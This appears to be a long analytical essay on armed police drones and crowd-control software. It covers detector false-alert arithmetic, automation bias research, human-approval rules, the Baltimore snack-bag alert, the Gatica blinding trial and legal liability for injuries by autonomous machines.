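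Software can also learn its rules from examples. Leng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning*, have a model write rules such as "in this kind of scene, treat this event as that kind of anomaly". With the learned rules, a model's score for identifying violent footage on a standard test rose from 60% to 73%. They acknowledge that people with different attitudes to risk may judge the same video differently. In policing, the rules could also become circular. Footage of riots often shows tear gas, so software might learn to treat gas as a sign of a riot. If police then released gas, the software could count it as evidence for releasing more.

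The best recent evidence on leading models concerns accidents rather than crowds. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) showed six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, five-second clips of real footage, mostly from dashboard cameras, and asked whether to issue a warning. Human raters judged some of the same footage. They averaged 0.73 at distinguishing the moment just after a hazard appeared from the moment just before, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Astra and Argon scored about 0.06 lower, and the other four models scored lower still.

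People weren't clearly better at avoiding false alarms. The models warned on 4% to 16% of the stretches without a hazard, while the human raters warned on 13% of a smaller set.

To check what the models were reacting to, Vasileva also used a video editor to erase the vehicle or person that caused the accident. Where this worked, Astra's rate of warnings just before impact fell by 77 percentage points, so it had mostly been responding to the hazard and not just to a busy road. Opus 5.5 still warned in 25 of the 81 successfully edited clips, and a human observer agreed with only three of those warnings. Police could run a similar test on crowd software: erase the firebomb from a video and see whether the software still flags the masked man who was holding it.

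Marches may be harder to judge than most of the scenes in these tests, because people run, shout and wave flagpoles at peaceful marches as well as violent ones. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), an earlier study, tested 13 models on hazards in several settings and found that those that caught more hazards also raised more false alarms. The models did reasonably well in everyday scenes, where danger looks unusual, but gave warnings indiscriminately in driving, where safe and dangerous moments look alike.

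None of these studies tested whether a model could decide if force was necessary against a particular protester, so Sinclair's assumption remains largely untested. However, today's models may be much closer to meeting it than the French software was.

### Twenty dangerous people in a crowd of 10,000

Even a very accurate detector will make many mistakes if it searches a large crowd for a few people. Suppose that 20 people in a crowd of 10,000 are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

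- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alerts: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are right: 19 ÷ 119 ≈ 16%

If software that correctly classifies 99% of people checks a crowd of 9,980 harmless people and 20 who may lawfully be targeted, about five out of six people it flags will be harmless. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless people, it will produce about ten false alerts, and 66% of its alerts will be right. For 95% of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only one of the 9,980.

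A detector can look much better in a test than in a real crowd, because dangerous cases usually make up a far larger share of the test. Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Anticipate Violence?*, trained software to predict violence from the last few seconds before it starts. The best version caught 95% of the risky clips, and 92% of its alerts were right. But 62 of the 91 test clips were risky, and the figures imply that it wrongly flagged five of the 29 normal ones, or 17%. At that rate, it would produce about 1,700 false alerts in the crowd of 10,000, and only about 1% of its alerts would be right.

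That comparison is rough because twenty-nine clips are too few to measure a false-alert rate well, and some came from films. Penchala and colleagues don't claim that their software detects intent. It uses the face of only the largest person in each frame, so it would need a different design to assess individuals in a crowd.

Police could raise the share of correct alerts by searching only where there is already trouble. If ten of 40 people at a barrier are throwing stones, the first detector would give 9.5 true alerts and 0.3 false ones on average, so 97% of its alerts would be correct. An operator might also discard many false alerts, if they had time to check them.

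The problem gets worse over the hours a march lasts. Suppose the better detector, with its 0.1% error rate, checks everyone once a minute. If each check were independent, it would wrongly flag about 6% of the peaceful marchers within an hour, or roughly 580 people. Real mistakes tend to repeat on the same people, so the number would probably be lower, but the detector might flag a man with an oddly shaped umbrella all afternoon.

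The calculation also assumes that anyone dangerous is a lawful target. If seven of the 19 have dropped their stones by the time a drone has a clear shot, only 12 of the first detector's 119 alerts, about 10%, point to someone who is still a threat. And police might be able to arrest some of those 12 instead.

### When the weapon is gas

Now suppose the detector marks all 20 dangerous people and no one else. A drone drops a gas canister near some of them, and the gas spreads into a cloud 20 metres across, which covers about 300 square metres. At one person per square metre, about 300 people are in the gas. If five of them are dangerous, the software correctly cleared the other 98%.

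Better recognition could help a machine aim a projectile, but using gas requires deciding whether violence by a few people justifies dispersing everyone. According to Human Rights Watch, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that authorities must make every effort to tell violent people from peaceful ones and must not blame the peaceful ones for sporadic violence by others.

The law sets no percentage at which an assembly stops being peaceful. Twenty people throwing stones in one corner of a square are a different problem from twenty people with firebombs spread through it. It also matters whether others are joining them. Software can supply some of these facts. It could report that the number of stone-throwers has grown from 20 to 60. It could also measure density, as the French software did, and warn that the street people would use to escape is already packed, which would be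 a reason to hold back the gas.

Good recognition may even make gas harder to justify. If police know where the 20 people are and what they are wearing, they have a better chance of arresting them, at the march or later using the video. Dispersal is lawful only if such measures wouldn't be enough. Sometimes they aren't, such as when people are throwing firebombs from the middle of a crowd too dense for officers to get through. But people can't easily get out of a crowd like that either, so whoever decides whether to release gas has to weigh the burns it might prevent against the risk of a crush.

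## Whether human approval amounts to control

Supporters of human authorization want a person to weigh the risk of burns against the risk of a crush before a machine drops gas. A rule that makes that person press a button can't make them think first. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement about weapons of war, saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgment.

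### When the software disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A drone pilot might spray a bystander because the software flagged him, or miss a child because the software didn't flag her.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had volunteers play drone operators. Each player saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the player had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a second opinion, and the player could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told players that it could be wrong, but not that its answers were random.

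In the first experiment, with 135 people, players were right 72% of the time before they received the robot's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, they switched in 67% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Unlike a pilot with live video, these players couldn't look at the marked image again, so they had reason to consider a second opinion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested something closer to the pilot's situation. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice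 from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of all trials and cadets in 3.9%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. These rates are far lower than in the missile game, probably in part because people could check the advice against the picture. Military training may also have helped the cadets, but they took the test three years after the public did and knew more about AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

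Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. A police drone pilot who distrusts the software may likewise drop the gas even when it correctly warns that a child has walked into the target area. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

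A little training may not be enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, found automation bias among people with a little knowledge of AI and less among those who knew the most. The layout of the screen also matters. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A police screen that lets a commander approve gas with one tap but requires a written reason to refuse would likewise make refusal less likely.

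Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on realistic tasks. But those experts had regular practice, and a commander might approve the use of gas from a drone only once in several years.

### Seconds to decide and several drones to watch

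Bode (2025) writes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to approve a shot. They may sit for hours with nothing useful to do and then have to act at once on the output of a system they don't fully understand. Bode concludes that they formally authorize the force but have little control over it.

Operators facing an incoming missile have no choice but to approve a response within seconds. Gas takes seconds to fall and longer to spread, so it can't stop a firebomb already in someone's hand. Police therefore have little excuse for approving gas in two seconds. Firing a projectile at the person with the firebomb is a harder case, because a few seconds can matter.

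However long the operator looks, the camera may not clearly show both what a person is holding and the whole area the gas could reach. From 30 metres up, a camera with a ten-degree field of view shows a strip of ground about five metres wide. That may be enough to see a bottle in a hand, but the gas from one canister can spread over 20 metres. To see that whole area, the operator has to zoom out to about 37 degrees. The bottle may still be visible on a large, sharp screen. But if the operator is watching several drones in windows 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about three centimetres and a hand is roughly three pixels across.

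Separate camera feeds also make it hard to keep a coherent picture of the whole scene, as *FleetScape* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. How many drones one person can handle depends on the job. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that experienced military operators could supervise up to 15 drones, which mostly meant watching for faults, but could manage the mission and payload of only about three.

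The best evidence for larger numbers comes from parcel delivery. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) worked with Wing, a drone-delivery company, to test its pilots in a simulator. The pilots' workload was not significantly higher with a target of 80 to 100 drones in the air than with 25 to 30. However, only six pilots took part in the busier session, and their job was to watch for other aircraft and bad weather and pause operations if necessary, not to judge what people on the ground were doing.

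If an approver needs 20 seconds to study the crowd before each release, and each drone is ready to drop a canister every minute, three drones would take up all of the approver's time. With a fourth, the approver would have to spend less time on each decision or let the drones wait. A police force that wants real approvals should make the drones wait, and preferably give each approver only one armed drone at a time.

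### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues more broadly against relying on human oversight. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents he reviewed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because even an official who approves everything counts as human involvement. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and most of the studies Green cites suggest that they can't reliably. The policies that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it, and some of their remedies can backfire. Explaining a system's output, for example, can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

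Green thinks these policies also do harm, because they reassure people about software that nobody should have bought. If police say their targeting software is safe because an officer will catch its frequent mistakes, his answer is that they should fix the software or stop using it. It is also odd to adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask the same people to find its errors.

He would first require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that their staff can oversee it. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For an armed drone, the evidence could come from a test using staged footage. A force could show its commanders 200 requests to release gas, half of them unjustified, and publish how many of the unjustified ones they approved.

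Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a commander can check whether a street is open. Green's remedy also can't replace the decision on the day, because a city council that approves the purchase of a drone can't see who will be under it when it is used. His objection is strong against a rule that merely requires human approval, but weaker against one that specifies what the person must check and tests whether they can check it.

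### Facial-recognition matches

Police have already had to review software's suggestions about whom to stop. Green reports that in London's trials of live facial recognition, officers judged matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Independent researchers who watched six of the trials counted 42 matches. Officers considered 26 of them credible, but the researchers could confirm only eight. The review had some effect, since officers rejected the other 16 matches, but they still stopped 14 people who had been misidentified.

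In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched blurred security footage to his old driving licence photo. Green describes the arrest as resting solely on the match, though police had also made a nominal second check. They showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked out Williams, but the contractor had seen the thief only in the same footage.

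In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Again, facial-recognition software had produced her photo and a witness, this time the victim, had picked it out. The software searches for people who look alike, so a line-up based on its result may show the witness an innocent person who resembles the culprit. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

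A second approver for an armed drone could make the same mistake as the contractor. If the pilot sends the commander a cropped picture of a man with a red box around him, the commander will mostly judge whether the picture looks like a man throwing something. An officer standing in the street would be a better check, because they can see what happened before and after, from another angle. The Detroit police also had time to look for other evidence before arresting anyone, but a commander at a riot may not have that time.

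### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, that he had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. After Omnilert, software that scans the school's camera feeds for guns, flagged him, several police officers arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

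The people whose job was to review the alert got it right. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a member of the police department review it and cancel it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reports the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station because it is after hours.
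- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal hadn't seen the cancellation. According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, although most had no part in deciding how to respond. School officials said administrators had received in-person training, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

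The review failed because the reviewers' cancellation was only another message, which didn't stop anyone from acting on the first one. Three people had rejected the image, but the officers received a report of a person with a weapon that didn't mention this doubt, and they drew their guns without having seen the image. When they looked at it afterwards, several thought it looked more like a bag, as WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reported.

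The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the system as one "based on human verification". That fairly describes the first two minutes after the alert, but things went wrong in the next 17. On an armed drone, a cancellation would have to lock the release mechanism until someone gave a new approval, so that a person who missed the cancellation couldn't drop anything.

### Rules that already require approval

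Some police already need a senior officer's permission to use ordinary weapons on crowds. A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 48, allows police to use projectiles and chemical irritants at a protest only to defend against a threat to life or serious injury, or to bring a dangerous and unlawful situation under control. They must first try to calm things down, give repeated warnings, let people leave and make a reasonable effort to target only those who are violent. Only a commanding officer at the scene may authorize tear gas. Police must publish a summary of each use, normally within 60 days.

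In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a federal judge in Denver temporarily required police to get approval from a supervisor at the scene, ranked captain or above, before using projectiles or irritants. The supervisor could give approval only in response to specific acts of violence or destruction that he or she had personally seen. Police also had to leave people a safe way out before using gas, and record video throughout.

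British police divide the decision to use baton rounds, which are plastic projectiles, between commanders and the officer who fires. A senior commander first authorizes officers to have the launchers available, and a commander must normally make a further decision before officers fire them during disorder. The officer who fires must still be able to justify each round, but needn't wait for that further decision if someone's life is in immediate danger. In the London riots of August 2011, police had baton rounds available but didn't fire any.

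The rules for California and Denver are written for an approver who is at the scene. A commander watching the drone's video from headquarters couldn't authorize tear gas under the California law, however good the picture.

Evidence on whether police follow such rules is patchy and not very encouraging. In Portland, Oregon, a judge restricted the police's use of projectiles on 26 June 2020. Officers broke the order four days later, and the judge later held the city in contempt for it. In July 2025, in the fourth year of California's law, a federal judge had to issue a temporary order barring Los Angeles police from using projectiles and irritants on journalists who posed no threat. Denver's independent police monitor found that the police had kept poor records of the munitions they used in the first days of the 2020 protests, and that many officers had no video.

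Those cases show that officers sometimes ignore limits on force, but not how well approval works. Measuring that would require knowing how often officers asked for permission and how often commanders refused, and police rarely publish refusals. A drone has one practical advantage, because its maker can build it to keep the canister locked without an approval, while an officer with a launcher can fire without one.

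### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use the systems, including police forces, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At least two such people must separately confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate.

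An armed drone might not be covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes facial recognition and some software that assesses a person's risk of offending, but it doesn't mention weapons or software that detects throwing. A drone that chose targets by their behaviour alone could fall outside the list. (The Act's exemption for military, defence and national security purposes wouldn't normally cover crowd policing.)

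The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Even where the duties apply, they concern how people supervise software. They don't require a commander to name a threat or check that a street is open before releasing gas.

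### What an approval should contain

The experiments, the police cases and the existing rules suggest the following requirements for gas from a drone.

| Requirement | In practice |
|---|---|
| A named and trained person | A commander at the scene, whom the force has tested on staged requests |
| A view of the target area | Live video that covers the whole area the gas may reach, and a report from officers on the ground |
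| A stated threat | Who is doing what now, and why arrests or waiting won't work |
| A warning | Officers confirm that people could hear it and had time to leave |
| An open exit | Someone has just checked it |
| A limit | One canister, on one marked area, within 15 seconds |
| Power to abort | The commander, the pilot or an officer near the crowd can lock the release |
| A record | Video, the commander's words, and every refusal and cancellation |

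The commander should state the threat before seeing what the software proposes. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms when they make a preliminary decision first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest the same for life-or-death choices, though the experiment they cite was about planning healthy meals.

Nobody can abort once the canister is falling. The 15-second limit is based on walking speed. A person walking at about 1.3 metres per second crosses a cloud 20 metres wide in roughly 15 seconds, so after that the people in a moving crowd's path through the area may be entirely different. The limit should be shorter if people are running.

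The force shouldn't set a target for refusals. A commander who refuses nothing may be careless, or may be getting only well-founded requests. Tests that mix unjustified requests with justified ones are a better way to find out which is true.

### Six canisters

Suppose a drone carries six canisters and can drop one every 45 seconds. A dozen people behind a barricade are throwing firebombs at officers who can't reach them. Police have warned the crowd, and the street to the south is open. The commander can approve the whole flight or each canister separately.

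| Canister | Scene just before release | One approval for the flight | One approval per canister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firebombs still coming, exit open | Dropped | Approved |
| 2 | Four people still throwing, others leaving | Dropped | Approved |
| 3 | Gas hides the ground from the camera | Dropped | Refused: no view |
| 4 | The throwers have gone, and medics are treating someone | Dropped | Refused: no threat |
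| 5 | A police van has blocked the street to the south | Dropped | Refused: no exit |
| 6 | Throwing starts again 50 metres away, among people who heard no warning | Dropped on the old spot | Refused until police warn them |

A conscientious commander who had approved the flight could still recall the drone after the second canister. But unless somebody objected in time, the drone would keep releasing gas, and the last four releases would have no human authorization in the strict sense. Approving the flight, like the British decision to make baton rounds available, is a sensible first step, but it shouldn't authorize any release.

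As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose that before each canister after the first, the scene has a one-in-five chance of changing enough to make the approval wrong, and that once wrong, the approval stays wrong. The chance that a single approval remains good for all six canisters is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If nobody intervenes, an average of 2.3 canisters per flight will fall on a scene the commander never approved.

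Now suppose the commander has to look again before each canister but is tired, and notices only half the time that the scene has changed. The average falls to about 0.6, because a commander who misses a change may catch it 45 seconds later. With 300 people under each cloud, that prevents roughly 500 exposures per flight, counting some people more than once. Requiring approval for each canister can therefore help even when the person giving it often misses changes.

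That calculation assumes that each judgment is independent. A commander who mistakes the stewards in yellow vests for the attackers will probably repeat the mistake at every canister. More approvals from the same person don't correct such an error, but an officer near the barricade who can lock the release might.

Six separate approvals at 20 seconds each would take two minutes, though the commander can do part of that work during the 45 seconds between drops. If the commander can't finish the checks before the next canister is ready, the drone has to wait.

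## Who answers when a police machine injures someone

If a drone releases gas only when a named commander approves it, everyone can find out who decided. It is less certain that the commander, or anyone else, will have to answer for an injury. Even when an officer fires by hand and investigators prove it, a court may hold nobody responsible.

### The blinding of Gustavo Gatica

On 8 November 2019, Gustavo Gatica, a 21-year-old student, was among demonstrators throwing stones at police in Santiago. Two pellets from a police shotgun hit him in the face and blinded him in both eyes. He was one of hundreds of people who suffered eye injuries during the Chilean protests.

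The police's internal inquiry suggested in December that protesters had caused the injury, according to Amnesty International (2020). Investigators had not taken a statement from Claudio Crespo, a lieutenant colonel who helped command the operation and had fired 170 cartridges containing 2,040 pellets that day.

Detectives from a separate police force identified Crespo. They reviewed more than 11,000 audio and video files and built a 3D reconstruction of the scene, according to El Sur's *Formalizan a excarabinero acusado de disparar y dejar ciego a Gustavo Gatica* (2020). Prosecutors said he fired from 25.4 metres away. Detectives arrested Crespo in August 2020, nine months after the shooting. His own force had already dismissed him for how he downloaded footage from the camera he wore that day.

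At the trial, Crespo's lawyers argued that no witness or video directly showed him firing the shot, and that nobody can control where a shotgun's pellets land. Prosecutors replied that police trained officers to aim between the knee and the ankle from more than 30 metres away, as El Ciudadano's *Crespo’s Defense Claims No Audio-Visual Evidence While Prosecution Argues Intent to Injure* reported.

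In January 2026 the court found that Crespo had fired the shot but acquitted him. *¿Impunidad en el caso Crespo?* (2026), from LyD, a Chilean think tank that defends the verdict, sets out the court's reasoning. To convict him of ill-treatment, the court needed proof that he had broken a specific police regulation. It held that only two regulations applied and that he had followed both. Protesters were throwing firebombs, the police had run out of gas, the water cannon was refilling, and a superior had ordered him to fire. Because the pellets scatter, the court also couldn't conclude that he had aimed at Gatica's eyes.

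The court applied a 2023 law retroactively to the charge of causing grave injury. The law presumes that an officer who repels a serious attack has used reasonable means, so prosecutors had to prove that the means were unreasonable. Gatica had a stone in his hand when the pellets hit him.

On 3 August 2026 an appeals court unanimously refused a new trial, which exhausted Gustavo Gatica's appeals within Chile, according to Chilevisión's *Corte rechazó anular juicio contra Claudio Crespo por caso Gustavo Gatica* (2026). Gatica, by then a member of Congress, had written after the verdict: "We have the truth, but we still don't have justice."

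LyD compared the verdict with 11 other Chilean rulings on riot shotguns, of which seven were acquittals and four were convictions. In one of the convictions, the court inferred intent because the officer had fired from three metres, too close for the pellets to spread. An inaccurate weapon can therefore reduce the legal risk to the officer who fires it, even though it is more dangerous to bystanders.

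Crespo's lawyers also argued that the institution that approved the ammunition shared responsibility, according to Latin America Reports' *The acquittal of Claudio Crespo* (2026). The argument is serious, but one officer's criminal trial was a poor place to settle it.

### Court orders against US federal agents

Many American protesters have asked judges to restrict future force instead of waiting to sue over an injury. Judges granted several such orders against federal immigration agents in 2025 and 2026, and appeals courts cut most of them back.

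In September 2025, a judge in Los Angeles restricted force against journalists, legal observers and protesters. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed the order in *LA Press Club v. Noem* (April 2026). It agreed that the order's basis was sound but found it too broad because it protected people who weren't part of the lawsuit.

The trial judge issued a narrower version on 10 July, which covers the named plaintiffs and the members of two press organizations. In the *Order Granting Revised Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026), he refused the government's requests to limit the ban on shots at the head and other sensitive areas to wilful strikes, and to excuse any officer who believed in good faith that they were complying. An operator who trusted faulty targeting software could have relied on either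 change.

Protesters in Portland, Oregon, lost on 10 November, when a different Ninth Circuit panel threw out a judge's entire order in *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026). The order had allowed agents to use crowd-control munitions only against an imminent threat of physical harm, and had required clearer identifying marks on their uniforms. The panel held that agents may use non-lethal force to clear a crowd without waiting for such a threat, and that a court can't redesign their uniforms. It also called the plaintiffs "unfortunate collateral casualties", finding no proof that agents had meant to punish them for protesting. One judge would have kept a ban on shots at the head, neck or torso unless deadly force was justified.

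In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis in Chicago restricted agents' use of force. The appeals court suspended her order within two weeks, finding it too broad. The plaintiffs moved to drop the case in December, after most of the agents had left the city, and the order is no longer in force.

The Los Angeles and Portland cases depended largely on claims of retaliation against journalists, which require proof of motive. Software has no motive, so a plaintiff hit by an autonomous machine would have to prove that whoever configured or deployed it meant to retaliate.

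### Suing for damages

Someone injured by city police can sue under section 1983, the federal law that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A plaintiff claiming excessive force doesn't have to prove malice, but usually has to show that an officer "seized" them, which can include hitting them with a projectile, and that the force was unreasonable.

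The officer can still escape liability through qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier decisions had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. This defence is easier to make when the weapon is new. In *Mattos v. Agarano* (2011), the Ninth Circuit considered two women whom police had shocked with Tasers, one of them seven months pregnant. It held that the force they described was excessive, but that the officers were immune because the law on Tasers had been unclear. The first people injured by a police drone could likewise win a ruling that helps later plaintiffs but receive no damages themselves.

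A city has no qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its officers do. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or seriously inadequate training caused the violation. Supervisors are liable only for their own part in it. The machine's maker can be sued separately under state law if the machine was defective or the maker failed to warn of a danger.

Federal agents are harder to sue personally, because the Supreme Court now allows almost no such suits. The main alternative is a claim against the government for an employee's wrongful act. Software isn't an employee, so the plaintiff would need to show that someone in the agency acted wrongly. The government might reply that choosing the machine was a policy decision for which it has legal immunity.

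### Changing one fact at a time

A protester in an American city might lose an eye to a sponge round while standing next to a man throwing bottles. If several officers fired launchers at about the same time, she may never learn whose round hit her.

If one officer instead operates a turret from a police station, the system can record who fired and when, which makes identity and causation much easier to prove. If a commander ordered the shot by radio, the injured person can sue both the officer and the commander. The dispute would be over whether a reasonable officer who saw the same picture on the screen would have fired. Qualified immunity would probably be the biggest obstacle, since few courts have considered remote force.

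If a drone dropped gas on her to empty a square, she would also face doubt about whether the police had "seized" her. In *Dundon v. Kirchmeier* (2023), another federal appeals court granted immunity to police who had used tear gas and water hoses on pipeline protesters in North Dakota, because it wasn't clearly established that force meant to drive people away "seizes" them.

Now suppose software draws a red box around a target for the operator to approve. It marks the woman instead of the bottle-thrower, and the operator approves the shot. The mistake doesn't necessarily defeat her claim. In *Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012), police breaking up a student party fired pepper balls into a group and hit a student in the eye. The Ninth Circuit treated him as seized whether or not the officers had meant to hit him in particular, and it denied them immunity.

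The operator can argue that it was reasonable to trust the software. Courts let officers rely on information from colleagues, and a judge might extend this to a tested system. To rebut this argument, the injured person would need the system's error rates and proof that the operator or commander knew about them. She could also blame the city for poor training, but courts usually expect a pattern of similar violations first, which puts early victims at a disadvantage.

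The maker might point out that its manual told operators to verify every target. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

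Finally, the software might fire without approval. Nobody would then have chosen to shoot the woman, so proof of intent would depend on what the police meant to do when they switched the turret on. *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) offers two comparisons. Police had blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure because the roadblock had stopped him as intended. It added that if a parked police car slipped its brake and pinned a passer-by, that would probably be an ordinary accident and not a constitutional violation.

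An autonomous turret that hits the bottle-thrower is clearly like the roadblock. If it misidentifies the woman and hits her, she would argue that the police set it up to shoot people and it shot a person, while the city would compare the shooting to the slipped brake. Her argument seems better to me only if the turret worked as designed. A short circuit that fired it at random would be much closer to an accident.

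It may be easier to hold a city responsible for a wrong shot when software fires it than when an officer does. The city can say that an officer broke its rules, but a turret that follows its settings is carrying out the city's instructions. If the police chief has final authority over those settings, they are close to being official policy. The injured person would still have to prove that the city knew of an obvious risk and disregarded it.

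A police machine can't be a defendant. Techdirt's *9th circuit* page describes a 2026 ruling in a different field, computer hacking, in which the court held that the person behind an AI agent, not the agent, gains access to a computer. With a police machine, it is difficult to work out who that person is.

| Who or what fires | Identity | Intent | Negligence or unreasonable force | Causation | Most promising defendant |
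|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with launchers | Hard if several fire | Hard if the shot scatters | Depends on what the officer could see | Hard if several fire | The officer |
| Remote operator | Easy with a log | Easier with video and radio recordings | Depends on what the screen showed | Easy with a log | Operator or commander |
| Operator approving the software's target | Easy for the operator, harder for whoever set the software | Disputed if the software chose the wrong person | Harder, because trusting the software may seem reasonable | Operator and maker blame each other | City or maker, sometimes the operator |
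| Software alone | A log shows who activated it | Depends on the purpose of deploying it | Depends on testing, settings and deployment | Needs technical evidence | City or maker |

Individual programmers hardly appear in the table because each usually writes a small part of the system, and their employer normally answers for their mistakes. A programmer who knowingly hid a dangerous fault would be an exception.

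### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous machines create a problem that better laws can't fix. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap".

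Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control choices that it makes for itself.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending it, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.
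- The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that people still decide how to program autonomous weapons and when to use them, and can answer for those decisions. Marcus Schulzke argued the same year that people along the chain of command can share responsibility. Isaac Taylor (2021) argues that groups such as armies and companies may be responsible even when no single member is.

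These replies are fairly convincing for police machines. A police force can freeze the software before a march, test that version and refuse to use it if the results are poor, so it needn't deploy the constantly changing machine that Matthias had in mind. And the law already makes people pay for harm they couldn't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was. A legislature could likewise make police forces liable for every wrongful injury by their machines, without proof of fault.

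That would pay for the woman's treatment, but it wouldn't identify anyone who deserved blame. If the council, the commander and the maker had all been careful, perhaps nobody would deserve it. Sparrow would find this unacceptable for a weapon. Yet Gatica's case shows that even when a human fires, people can be left without an answer they accept, and an injured protester may reasonably prefer guaranteed compensation to an uncertain prosecution.

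### Blaming the nearest person

The wrong person may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what had happened. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

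One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. But a light in the control room had led the operators to think a valve was closed, when it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. A drone pilot who sees "exit clear" on a screen could be misled in the same way if the software checked a map instead of the street.

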